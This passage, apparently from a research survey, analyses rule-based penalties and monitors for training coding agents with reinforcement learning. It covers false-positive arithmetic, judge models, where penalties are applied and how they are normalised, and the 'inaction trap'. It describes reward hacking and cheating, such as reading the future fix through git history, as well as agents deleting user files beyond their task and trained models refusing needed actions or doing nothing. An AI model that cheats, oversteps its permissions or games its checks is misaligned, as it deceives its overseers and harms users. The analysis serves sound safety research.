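| `git log --all` | the project's whole history | honest |
| `git log HEAD..origin/<branch>` | only commits that the starting point lacks | cheating, low severity |
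| `git -C /tmp/<path> log --all` | the whole history of another copy of the project | cheating, highest severity |

A regex for `log` followed by `--all` would flag the honest command and miss the one in the middle row.

*FrogNano* uses a third criterion, what the agent obtained. It tells the judging model to treat reading past commits as normal debugging and reading the future fix as a leak, and says that confusing the two is the most common source of false positives. The commit's date is the best evidence, since a commit from before the task's starting point can't be a leak. Issue numbers are less reliable. In the Django web framework, for example, commit messages cite bug tickets, while the benchmark names its tasks after pull requests, which are numbered separately.

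It is better to base the reward on the content of a command's output than on the command's name or a guess about intent, because the harness can compare the commit dates automatically. An even better option is for the trainer to remove later commits before training, so that `git log --all` can't reveal the fix and needs no penalty.

### What FrogNano's flags would have done as penalties

The rules in *FrogNano* searched shell commands, edits and claims of success. They flagged 546 of 2,499 trajectories, and the judge confirmed 31, a precision of 5.7%. Many of the false positives came from ordinary debugging with git, downloads of data linked in the bug report, and new tests that the agent had added for its own fix.

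If the 515 unconfirmed cases are counted as clean, a penalty on every flag would have wrongly hit 20.6% of all trajectories, or nearly 17 clean trajectories for every real case. FrogNano's developers built the rules for screening and made them "deliberately over-inclusive". They did not use the flags as penalties.

False flags would have affected most of the training data. FrogNano's training compares eight attempts at each task. If 20.9% of clean attempts (515 of 2,468) are falsely flagged, and the flags are independent, the chance that a group of eight clean attempts contains at least one false flag is $1 - 0.791^8$, or about 85%. In practice flags probably cluster, because the model is more likely to search the history for some bugs than for others, and this would lower the figure. When only some attempts in a group are flagged, the optimiser pushes the model away from whatever the flagged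 attempts did differently.

### The base-rate effect

FrogNano's precision is so low mainly because cheating was rare. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, meaning the share of trajectories that really contain the offence. With recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If FrogNano's rules missed nothing, then $\pi$ was 31/2,499, or 1.2%, with $r = 1$ and $f = 0.209$. The table keeps the same rules and changes only the base rate:

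| Share of trajectories with real cheating | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 1.2% (as measured) | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

A trainer who tested these rules on equal numbers of clean and cheating trajectories would therefore measure a precision of 83% and might consider them good enough to use as a penalty. The bottom row shows that as training reduces cheating, a growing share of the remaining penalties falls on clean trajectories, even though the rules haven't changed.

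To reach 90% precision at FrogNano's base rate, the rules would need a false-positive rate of about 0.14%, or roughly three false flags among the 2,468 clean trajectories. Automatic checkers are often far less precise. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents, a blind human review rejected all 31 of the checker's raw findings.

False positives also add up across rules. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested the checker for a commercial product that approves or blocks agents' calls. The checker is a small, fast model that scores each call against written rules, but the arithmetic is the same for regexes. With one-sentence rules, the model that Beno later chose for the product had an average false-positive rate of 2.49% over 23 rules. If the errors were independent, the share of harmless calls with at least one false flag would be

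$$1 - (1 - 0.0249)^{23} \approx 44\%$$

The measured share was 30.6%, or 77 of 252 harmless calls. It was lower partly because several false flags can fall on the same call, and partly because the 2.49% includes false flags on calls that broke some other rule. Since a small error rate for each rule still led to flags on nearly a third of the harmless calls, a trainer who penalises whole trajectories should report the share of clean trajectories with any flag as well as each rule's error rate.

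### When false positives change behaviour

A false positive doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. If a harmless command helps enough to outweigh an occasional penalty, the model can keep using it.

Suppose that stale build output sometimes makes the tests fail, so an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if it cleans up and 0.7 if it doesn't. Success earns a reward of 1. The rule wrongly flags a clean-up with probability $f$, and each flag costs $L$. The expected rewards are

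$$\text{clean up: } 0.9 - Lf \qquad\qquad \text{leave the files: } 0.7$$

Cleaning up becomes unprofitable once $Lf$ exceeds 0.2. With $L = 1$ and $f = 0.3$, it earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, less than the 0.7 for leaving the files. Training then favours the worse habit, and the success rate drifts from 90% towards 70%. With $f = 0.1$, cleaning up earns 0.8 and survives. In general, a harmless command survives if

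$$p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}} > Lf$$

where the left side is the amount by which the command raises the chance of success.

In this inequality, $f$ is the false-positive rate for clean-ups only. Suppose 1,000 harmless calls include 30 clean-ups, and the rule flags nine of the clean-ups and nothing else. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.9%, which looks safe, but its rate for clean-ups is 30%, which is enough to eliminate them at $L = 1$.

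When a harmless command doesn't affect task success, no task reward offsets the penalty if a rule wrongly flags it. For example, an agent that deletes its scratch files after the tests pass leaves a tidier project for the user but gets no extra reward. Any false-positive rate above zero on these deletions therefore means that cleaning up lowers the agent's expected reward.

The calculation assumes that training follows expected reward. This is only approximately true of standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so can give even a small $L$ a strong effect.

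Direct evidence for this kind of loss is limited. Yu's model similarly stopped taking a permitted action, creating calendar entries, after training, but Yu used the rules to select training examples and subtracted no penalty. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that monitors with higher validation accuracy led to less reward hacking, which is gaining reward without doing the task properly. Among idealised monitors, higher accuracy also led to better performance after training, but realistic monitors led to worse performance than this trend would predict. Accuracy counts both false positives and misses, so the result doesn't show how much of the lost performance came from false positives.

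### Path scopes and records of created files

The simplest remedy is a path scope, which exempts deletions in certain places, such as `/tmp` or the project folder. A record of created files is more precise. The harness lists the files that exist before the first call, and the agent may delete anything that isn't on the list. The trainer can also store permissions with each task, naming the original files that the user wants removed. With the set `deleted` from a before-and-after comparison, the last two remedies take only a few lines:

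```python
original = set(snapshot("/srv/app"))    # before the agent's first call
permitted = task["may_delete"]          # for example {"scratch.tmp", ".DS_Store"}

violations = {p for p in deleted if p in original and p not in permitted}
```

Suppose the agent in Qu and colleagues' folder also writes a script of its own, `check.py`, and removes it at the end. The rules give these verdicts on three of its deletions:

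| Deleted file | Correct verdict | Flag every `rm` | Exempt the project folder | Exempt files the agent created | Also exempt permitted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `check.py` | harmless | flagged | passes | passes | passes |
| `scratch.tmp` | harmless | flagged | passes | flagged | passes |
| `.env.old` | harmful | flagged | passes | flagged | flagged |

Only the last rule gets all three right. The path scope passes everything because the credentials are in the same folder as the trash. Path scopes also require each file's real location, which a relative path or a variable can hide, and someone has to maintain the list of safe folders for each project.

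*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that exceed their instructions, already relies on a record of this kind. It marks a deletion only if a file from the original repository is gone at the end and the user hadn't asked for its removal. When it counts unrequested new files, it ignores temporary ones that the agent removed before finishing. This requires an accurate snapshot of every starting state. Running a program can also change data files by accident, so the benchmark's developers inspect those cases by hand to determine whether the agent intended the change. The record should compare files' contents as well as their names, because a renamed file has a new path but its contents may still belong to the user.

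### Permissions stated in the task

Someone has to write the permissions for each task. A subtler drawback is that an agent shown them in the prompt may rely on them instead of inferring its limits. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model GLM-4.6, took an out-of-scope action in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3.9% and 15.8%. The agents were apparently worse at inferring limits than at following stated ones.

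A model trained only on prompts with explicit permissions might therefore look careful in training but overstep when a user simply writes "tidy this up". This is an inference, because the experiment measured existing models and did no training. The size of the effect also depends on the scenarios. For GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 to 2.6 points when Qu and colleagues also randomly varied the wording, files and other features. A sensible compromise is to keep the permissions in the reward program for every task but show them to the agent in only some prompts. The other prompts must still give enough information for a careful person to work out the limits, or the penalty will be arbitrary.

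### Rules joined by "and"

A trainer can also avoid penalising harmless commands by requiring several signs at once. Qwen3-Coder-Next's blocking rule matches only when a call contains both a repository link and a network keyword. Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, and a broader rule could block those calls. This rule allows a documentation download if the call has no repository link.

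The two signs often occur together in harmless calls, since programmers use repository links mostly to download things. If the signs were independent, and occurred in 5% and 4% of harmless calls, they would coincide in only 0.2%. An agent that clones a small example project linked in a bug report shows both signs, yet *FrogNano* lists this as legitimate work. *FrogNano*'s own criterion is narrower because it requires the request to target the upstream change for the current task, which the program can recognise by the project's name and the issue or pull request number.

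If a rule requires both "github.com" and "git" but searches for "git" anywhere in the string, the second condition adds nothing, because "github.com" contains those letters. The rule has to match "git" as a separate word.

Each condition added to a rule can only reduce its matches, so recall stays the same or falls. The trainer should test every new condition on known harmful calls as well as harmless ones.

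### A broad rule followed by a judge

The two-stage checking in AuraForge and FrogNano could also serve as a reward if it penalised only the cases that the judge confirms. In FrogNano's data, the judge would run on 22% of trajectories, and checking the other 78% would take almost no compute. Anthropic checks the actions of its deployed agent in the same two stages. A fast filter produces a single yes or no, and a model reasons at length only about the actions that the filter flags.

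FrogNano's judge can use evidence that a pattern can't interpret. It receives the submitted fix, the reference fix and the suspicious commands with their output. Its instructions warn that most candidates are false positives and tell it to answer "unclear" when the evidence is ambiguous.

When offences are rare, even a good judge can produce a large share of false penalties. A judge that confirmed all 31 real cases but also wrongly confirmed 2% of the 515 others would add about 10 false penalties, reducing its precision to about 75%. Agreement between judges can also be misleading. FrogNano's three judging models agreed 93% of the time, but models that called nearly everything clean would agree about as often. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.746. This indicates fairly consistent judgments, though consistent judges can still make the same mistakes.

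The wording of the judge's rules has a large effect on its accuracy. The one-sentence definitions left too many boundaries open. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to them, the share of harmless calls falsely flagged fell from 30.6% to 4.8%, and recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. Some of the improvement may come from closer agreement with the answer key, because the labels followed the boundaries in the fuller definitions from the start. All the calls were also synthetic.

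A second stage can't recover anything that the first stage missed, and it makes the reward slower and less reproducible.

### A ban that cost little

A very broad rule can still do little harm. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) disabled `git log` and `git show` while collecting examples for imitation and during reinforcement learning. An agent that tried either command got a message telling it to use something else. The rule blocks every honest use of those commands, so by the standards above it has very many false positives.

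They then tested the finished models on SWE-Bench Verified with the commands blocked and with them allowed:

| Model | Commands blocked | Commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% |

Lifting the restriction lowered the scores slightly. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had never learned to exploit these commands, so trying to exploit them worked less well than ordinary problem-solving.

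The result fits the break-even inequality. If reading the history rarely raises the chance of success on these tasks, the left side is close to zero and the model loses little by no longer reading it. A blocked call also carries no penalty beyond the lost turn.

The experiment doesn't show that the models lost nothing in training, because it restored the commands only for the test, after the models had learned to work without them. Measuring any loss would require training another model with the commands available, in repositories that contain no later commits. The differences are also small, at 4 and 15 tasks out of 500. The benchmark scores only whether the tests pass, so it wouldn't detect the loss of a skill such as explaining to a user when a bug first appeared. The result supports banning commands that the tasks seldom need, but not banning deletion, which many ordinary repairs depend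 on.

### Building a test set of harmless commands

A trainer can measure false positives before any penalty takes effect, using trajectories from the untrained model on ordinary tasks. Public collections such as the traces that Gui released can add commands from other models. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Save each call with its circumstances.** These include the task, the working directory, the output, and which files existed at the start.
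2. **Draw two samples.** A random sample of calls gives the overall false-positive rate. A second sample contains only calls with risky words such as `rm`, `git` or `curl`, because a random one may include few clean-ups.
3. **Label the calls without seeing the rule's verdict.** Two people work from the same written guide and mark each call as harmless, harmful or impossible to decide.
4. **Add harmless look-alikes.** Beno's include a dry run, a move to the trash and a deletion command quoted in a note. FrogNano's list includes reverting the agent's own edits with `git checkout` and writing throwaway test scripts.
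5. **Set some tasks aside.** The author of the rules should not see these until the final test.

The final test has to use whole groups of similar tasks that were held out while the rules were developed. Beno generated 2,643 calls in 106 families, each based on one scenario, and kept 44 entire families for the final test. If near-copies of the same clean-up appeared in both development and the final test, a rule could pass because its author had already corrected it for that case.

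Labels also need checking. In Beno's set, one model wrote the calls and labels, and another relabelled the calls blind from a written rulebook. They agreed on 99.9% of labels, which shows that the rulebook was clear, but people might still disagree with its criteria.

The number of harmless examples needed to test a rule depends on how low its false-positive rate has to be. If a rule flags none of $n$ independent harmless examples, its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. In the clean-up example with $L = 1$, the rate has to stay below 0.2, so 15 clean-ups without a flag would be enough. FrogNano's rules would need a rate below 0.14% for 90% precision, and showing that takes more than 2,100 harmless trajectories without a flag. Examples from the same task resemble each other and so aren't fully independent, which means more are needed in practice.

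The trainer should report results by type of command, because a single faulty rule can make the whole checker look mediocre. Qu and colleagues compared their rule-based checker with human labels on 50 runs and found that its precision was 76%. Every false positive came from a single scenario type out of 24, where a rule was reading an empty record of files.

Finally, the set should include pairs with identical text and opposite labels:

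```json
{"command": "rm -rf build", "cwd": "/srv/app", "task": "Fix the parser",
 "contents": "compiler output, created by the agent", "label": "harmless"}
{"command": "rm -rf build", "cwd": "/srv/app", "task": "Fix the parser",
 "contents": "handwritten scripts, present at the start", "label": "harmful"}
```

The same command can be harmless or harmful depending on the files it affects, and a rule that reads only the command must get one of the two cases wrong. If most of the remaining errors come from such pairs, further work on the pattern won't help, and the harness has to give the rule facts about the files.

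## Turning a match into a penalty

Even an accurate rule returns only a list of matches. The trainer has to turn that list into a number and decide which of the model's tokens the number applies to. Depending on these choices, a model trained with the same rule can learn to avoid one command, to avoid useful work around it, or to do nothing at all.

### Four failed attempts

Suppose four attempts at the same repair all fail the hidden tests. A rule against forced pushes matches no call in attempts 1 and 3, one call in attempt 2 and two calls in attempt 4. The outcome reward alone would teach the model nothing here, since all four rewards are 0. A penalty of 0.2 per match changes this:

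| Attempt | Matches | Reward | Reward minus the mean (−0.15) | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.25 | −1.51 |

The update now favours attempts 1 and 3, so the model learns to force-push less often and also picks up whatever else those two attempts had in common.

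### Once per attempt or once per match

If the trainer subtracts 0.2 once from each attempt with at least one match, the advantages before division become +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. Attempts 2 and 4 then count as equally bad, and a second forced push in the same attempt adds no further penalty.

Penalizing every match gives the agent a reason to stop after the first violation, but the total penalty has no limit. An agent that retries the same forbidden command 30 times loses 6 points, six times what it could earn by solving the task. False positives also add up. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, a clean attempt with 40 calls loses 0.08 on average, and longer attempts lose more even when the agent is equally careful. Counting matches only up to a fixed maximum, such as three, limits both effects.

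Comparing attempts within a group can also reward a violation. If the four attempts had 1, 3, 3 and 3 matches, the mean reward would be −0.5, and the first attempt would score 0.3 above it. Standard GRPO would then make that attempt's forced push more likely.

### The whole attempt or the offending call

Standard GRPO applies attempt 4's −0.25 to its two forced pushes and also to the search that located the bug. Useful searches also occur in clean attempts, so much of this error averages out over many groups, but this requires more attempts.

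The alternative is to attach the penalty to the tokens of the matching call, as the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes for malformed tool calls. This suits format errors because the error is entirely in those tokens. But the decision to run a destructive command often comes earlier, in reasoning such as "I'll wipe the folder and start again". Penalizing only the command's tokens doesn't make that reasoning less likely.

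Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, offers a middle course. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward at each point of an attempt. The advantage of a token is then a fading sum of later surprises:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \kappa^{l}\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much better or worse events turned out than the critic had estimated, and $\kappa$ is a decay factor below 1. With $\kappa = 0.99$, a token 100 places before a penalised call receives 37% of the penalty if the critic had not predicted it. The reasoning just before a destructive command therefore receives much of the penalty, while the search at the start of the attempt receives very little.

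The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the video company Kuaishou, gives this as one reason for choosing PPO over GRPO. Another reason is that many harnesses compress or split a long session. The resulting training samples share an outcome but have different histories, which makes it hard to decide which samples belong in a group.

Wang and colleagues also compare attempts within a group, but they divide each attempt into workflow stages, such as locating the bug and testing the fix, and compare a step only with steps from the same stage of other attempts. Their penalty caps the reward of a flagged step at −1, so the size of the penalty depends on the attempt's outcome. In a successful attempt, a flag lowers the reward by 1.5 or 2.5 points, depending on whether the stage met its goal. In a failed attempt, it lowers the reward by 0.2 points or not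 at all. Their rule would therefore make little difference among four failed attempts like those above.

### Ending the episode

HPCOpenenv, the environment with the nine regexes, ends the episode on a match and returns −1. The agent also loses any reward it could still have earned. An agent with a 60% chance of solving the task loses another 0.6 on average, even when the match is a false positive. Because the episode ends at the match, the model also gets no practice in repairing the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup.

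If a match ends the episode, an environment that penalizes every turn can give the agent a reason to trigger the rule. With penalties of 0.01 per turn and 0.2 per match, an agent with no chance of success scores higher by triggering the rule when it would otherwise use more than 20 further turns. HPCOpenenv's larger match penalty raises that threshold to 100 turns. Ending the episode makes most sense when the command has destroyed the environment and nothing useful can follow.

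### Normalising the penalty with the outcome or separately

The trainer can add the penalty to the outcome reward and normalise the sum, or normalise each one within the group and add the results. Take a group with two successes and two failures, where one attempt of each kind contains a match and a match costs 0.2:

| Attempt | Normalised together | Separately, equal weights | Separately, penalty weighted 0.2 |
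|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no match | +1.18 | +2 | +1.2 |
| Success, one match | +0.78 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Failure, no match | −0.78 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Failure, one match | −1.18 | −2 | −1.2 |

When a trainer normalises the outcome reward and the penalty separately and weights them equally, a success with one match ranks no higher than a failure with none. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, as it does when outcomes tie, so the trainer has to set the rule's importance with a weight applied after normalisation.

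This matters more when matches are rare. If one attempt in a group of eight has a match, its normalised penalty is −2.65 and each clean attempt gets +0.38. With equal weights, one false positive could then push a successful attempt below the failures.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues for normalising each reward separately, because adding the rewards first loses information. Suppose there are two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards, and one attempt earns nothing. GRPO gives the other attempt the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. The paper's method, also called GDPO, gives it twice as much advantage for earning both as for earning one.

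GDPO was tested against GRPO with the tool-calling rewards of Qian and colleagues, which score format and correctness. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy on BFCL with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation did worst, with no correctly formatted answers. A plausible reason is that correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so the format reward has little effect without the division. A small safety penalty could have little effect beside a large outcome reward for the same reason.

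*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still adds the advantages before the update, which implicitly weights them, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other. The objection is fair, but when adding a penalty, the trainer usually wants a weighting and mainly needs to know what it is.

### How large the penalty should be

If success earns 1 and penalties can total at most $P$, the worst successful attempt scores $1 - P$ and a failure with no penalties scores 0. Every success therefore ranks above every failure when $P$ is below 1. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general version of this condition, in which rewards for single steps are safe for the outcome when every behaviour that maximises their total also maximises the final result.

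That condition suits minor rules, such as one against repeated commands. For severe harm, a trainer may want to break it deliberately, because a repair that wipes a customer's database is worse than no repair. Tu and Tu's weights break it by letting blocked actions outweigh a finished task.

The penalty also has to outweigh what the forbidden command gains. Suppose the command raises the chance of success by $g$ and the rule catches it with probability $r$. The expected penalty exceeds the gain when $rL > g$. Together with the break-even condition for a harmless command, which raises the chance of success by $h$ and triggers the rule with probability $f$, this leaves a window:

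$$\frac{g}{r} < L < \frac{h}{f}$$

With $g = 0.1$, $r = 0.8$, $h = 0.2$ and $f = 0.3$, any penalty between 0.125 and 0.67 discourages the forbidden command without discouraging the harmless one. If recall fell to 10%, the lower limit would rise to 1 and no penalty would do both, so the trainer would have to improve the rule. This range and the break-even condition both assume that training follows expected reward.

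A model's behaviour may not change smoothly with the weight of a penalty. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. A clear change came only at 0.25. They conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, almost regardless of its weight. Avoiding a command is usually easier than repairing a program, so penalties on commands will probably work similarly.

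Their remedy was to give the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same condition suits rewards for good conduct but works poorly for penalties for harm, because deleting a database does the same damage whether or not the repair succeeds.

*RLNVR* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that penalties applied together should total no more than half of a typical positive reward. In that work, a text-writing model faced simultaneous penalties for copying, repetition and low diversity, and learned to echo its prompt as the safest option. The evidence for the exact figure is weak, because the paper gives a combined penalty of 0.85 both as the cause of the problem and as the level after the fix, and typical positive rewards were only 0.1 to 0.8.

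### The case for penalising the path

Li and Shi combine several of these choices in a method they call RLVP. Their theory starts from the variance of rewards within a group. If an attempt's reward is its outcome $O$ plus $\beta$ times a score $\Phi$ for its steps, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

In the four failed attempts, $\mathrm{Var}(O)$ and the covariance are both 0. With $\Phi$ as minus the number of matches and $\beta = 0.2$, the middle term is 0.04 × 0.6875 = 0.0275. Its square root is the standard deviation used for the last column of the first table. If forced pushes helped attempts to succeed, the covariance would be negative and the two signals would partly cancel.

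A penalty creates variance in reward whenever some attempts break the rule and others don't, which is common early in training. Credit for partial progress creates variance only if some attempts get further than others. Li and Shi considered the share of failing tests fixed as a partial score for 48 software repair tasks. Two thirds of the tasks had only one failing test, so no partial score was possible. A 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts at the remaining tasks and fixed no tests.

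Variance is necessary for learning but doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right thing, because a rule that flagged calls at random would also produce variance.

RLVP keeps the outcome reward and adds a second channel for rule rewards. A violation puts $-\lambda$ on the tokens of the offending call, and a call that fulfils a pending obligation, such as reading a file before changing it, earns $+\beta$. The trainer normalises the two channels separately and then combines them. In an ablation on file-operation tasks, folding the rule rewards into one score per attempt doubled the number of episodes the model needed to reach the target. This supports using a separate channel, but the ablation changed both the placement and the normalisation of the rewards, so it can't separate their effects.

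The paper condenses its advice into four design rules:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure the model sometimes produces the compliant action early in training, and choose a target that it can't game.

The most realistic test used TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands in a container. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with the harm penalty and five times on outcomes alone:

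| | With the harm penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell to less than a fifth, and the model became more active. The difference is much larger than the spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would make a capable agent solve fewer tasks. Li and Shi list this as a limitation. Their evidence that an agent can combine high success with few violations comes from simpler system administration and customer service tasks that they built themselves.

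### Does the rule read text or effects?

RLVP's rule engine takes only the action and the state before it as input, so it does not check the action's effects. The paper gives `rm -rf` and dropping a database as examples of destructive actions but doesn't include the full list, so it is unclear whether the rule would also match `find build -delete` or spare an `rm -rf` on the agent's own scratch folder.

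Li and Shi nevertheless call the harm penalty "un-gameable". Their appendix has a test of gameability, but it concerns theorem proving in Lean. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with five different signals, three runs each, after writing down the cheapest way to exploit each signal:

| Signal | Result over three runs |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid proof step | Kept proving theorems in all three |
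| Credit for progress towards the goal | Kept proving theorems in all three |
| The same credit, paid only if the proof succeeds | Kept proving theorems in all three, most consistently |
| Penalty for failed steps, plus credit for progress | Collapsed in two, full success in one |
| Penalty for failed steps alone | Collapsed in all three |

The test measured whether the model still proved theorems at the end of training. It did with the first signal, which Li and Shi had classed as gameable, so passing the test doesn't show that a signal resists gaming. The test is good evidence about penalties used alone, but it contains no shell commands, so it provides no evidence about the list of destructive commands.

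Their argument is stronger as a case against judge models, whose weaknesses training can exploit, than as a case for a fixed program, which also misses some violations. The same rule set the penalty and counted violations on TerminalBench, so the table would look the same if some of the harm had moved to forms outside the rule's list. A count of deleted files, independent of the rule, would have shown whether it had.

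### Learning to do nothing

If the reward consists only of penalties, the highest possible score is 0, and an agent can get it by making no calls, because it then never matches a rule. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. The collapsed runs in the last row of the table are an example.

An outcome reward gives the agent a reason to act only if acting pays. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per match, $m$ expected matches and a chance $p$ of success, acting beats doing nothing when

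$$p > \lambda m$$

The four failed attempts averaged 0.75 matches, so at $\lambda = 0.2$ an attempt would need a better than 15% chance of success to be worth more than doing nothing. On TerminalBench, the outcome-only model succeeded in 12.2% of episodes and averaged 3.71 violations per episode. If the trainer subtracted penalties from the total reward, a penalty above 0.033 per violation would make that behaviour worth less than doing nothing. The model trained with RLVP kept acting but dropped the forbidden commands.

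When every attempt in a group fails, the outcome reward adds nothing to the advantages, so it can't prevent an attempt that does nothing from being rewarded. If attempt 1 in the first table had run no commands, it would still have received +0.15.

A model can enter this trap more easily than it can leave it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a related case in which a model earns 1 for a right answer, loses $\lambda$ for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. A rational agent would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 50% for $\lambda = 1$. A model in training can fail to learn that policy. If it starts out answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training lowers its general tendency to answer.

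The paper expresses the probability of answering as a logistic function $\sigma(v)$, so updates to $v$ scale with $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. That factor is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 once the model answers 1% of the time. Many trainers add a term that pulls the model back towards its starting point, but this pull is multiplied by the same factor, so it weakens too. Sampling in groups has a similar effect. If an agent acts in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain any action.

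A sensible-looking rule may still fail when combined with an outcome reward. Li and Shi applied general rules, such as confirming before a call, on an airline customer service benchmark. Within a few iterations the model stopped making the risky calls, which were often the ones the customer needed. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem when the trainer phased them out early. On average, though, none of the rule sets beat training on outcomes alone. Yu's airline agent similarly changed no bookings after preference training on rule verdicts, which involved no numerical penalty.

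This result complicates the advice to penalise outcome-neutral behaviour, because a rule is neutral in training only if the model can already carry out the compliant version of the behaviour. The agent could have confirmed first and then made the call without worsening the outcome, but avoiding the call was easier to learn.

### Credit, demonstrations and fading

The first proposed remedy is to give credit for the compliant action. On another set of software repair tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model solved essentially none, so it learned nothing from the outcome reward. With penalties and credits, its productive actions per episode rose from about 1.5 to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and it repeated failed commands less often. Li and Shi point out that the credit directly rewarded some of the extra activity, and the model still solved no tasks. The experiment shows that credit can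 keep an agent active, but not that it helps the agent succeed.

Wang and colleagues made the opposite choice for their command rules, which only subtract points, because a model can exploit any positive reward. The two designs are compatible, since their model also earned rewards for completed stages and so had another incentive to act. Where credit is the only incentive, the trainer should give it once per obligation, or an agent could read the same file repeatedly for points.

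Rewards can't reinforce an action the agent never takes. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent has to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skips either step, the write reports success but changes nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, and every method that relied on rewards alone stayed at zero. After one demonstration generated from the rule, the model solved every held-out version. The task is artificial, but it shows why training should start with a few demonstrations.

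The last fix is to fade out the penalties and credits once violations have almost stopped. On the file-operation tasks, constant penalties and credits led to long, over-careful episodes, and fading them prevented the loss in final success. The risk is that violations return. If a rule is truly outcome-neutral, nothing pushes the model back towards breaking it. But Li and Shi also write that breaking such rules often raises apparent success, in which case the outcome reward would start to reinforce violations again. A trainer who removes the penalty should therefore keep counting matches.

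*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training may stop a model from exploring tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. A cautious schedule would start with a small penalty, raise it once the model can do the task, and lower it after the violations stop. The published ablation of the full recipe doesn't test such a schedule, but it shows that the penalty without credit and demonstrations gave unreliable results across runs, while the full recipe gave high success and few violations in every run.

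### Penalties in two production models

The developers of two large coding models use penalties mostly to keep the agent's behavior orderly. Besides the token-level penalty for malformed calls, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a penalty on the whole attempt when the agent exceeds its turn limit. An agent can most easily avoid this penalty by giving up early, so it comes close to the kind that the first design rule forbids. The outcome reward evidently prevented early quitting, since the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns during training.

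The KwaiKAT Team arranges its rule rewards in three layers:

- **Task score.** This has the highest weight, and the agent earns it only if every test for the bug and every existing test passes.
- **Conduct.** These rules apply whether or not the task succeeds. They penalise repeated or garbled text, calls with missing or wrong parameters, calls written inside the reasoning, repeats of a tool within one turn and too many parallel calls. Another rule encourages the agent to delete its temporary scripts, logs and cache files at the end.
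- **Credit for failed attempts.** The agent earns something for finding the relevant files and for passing some of the tests.

The rule on temporary files gives the agent a reason to clean up after the tests pass, and that benefit can outweigh an occasional false positive on those deletions.

The third layer addresses the inaction trap, because an agent that does nothing finds no files. Its two parts, credit for finding the right file and credit for newly passing tests, may not help equally. Li and Shi's figures suggest that on hard repairs, every attempt would often earn zero credit for newly passing tests. Attempts are more likely to differ in whether they find the right file, because that is easier.

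The designs compare as follows:

| System | What triggers a penalty | Where it applies | In failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shi | Destructive commands, skipped preconditions | Tokens of the call | Full penalty |
| Wang and colleagues | Empty or repeated commands | The flagged step, compared within its stage | 0.2 points or nothing |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Malformed calls; too many turns | Tokens of the call; whole attempt | Both apply |
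| KwaiKAT Team | Untidy text and tool use | Single turns or whole attempt, through PPO | Full penalty |

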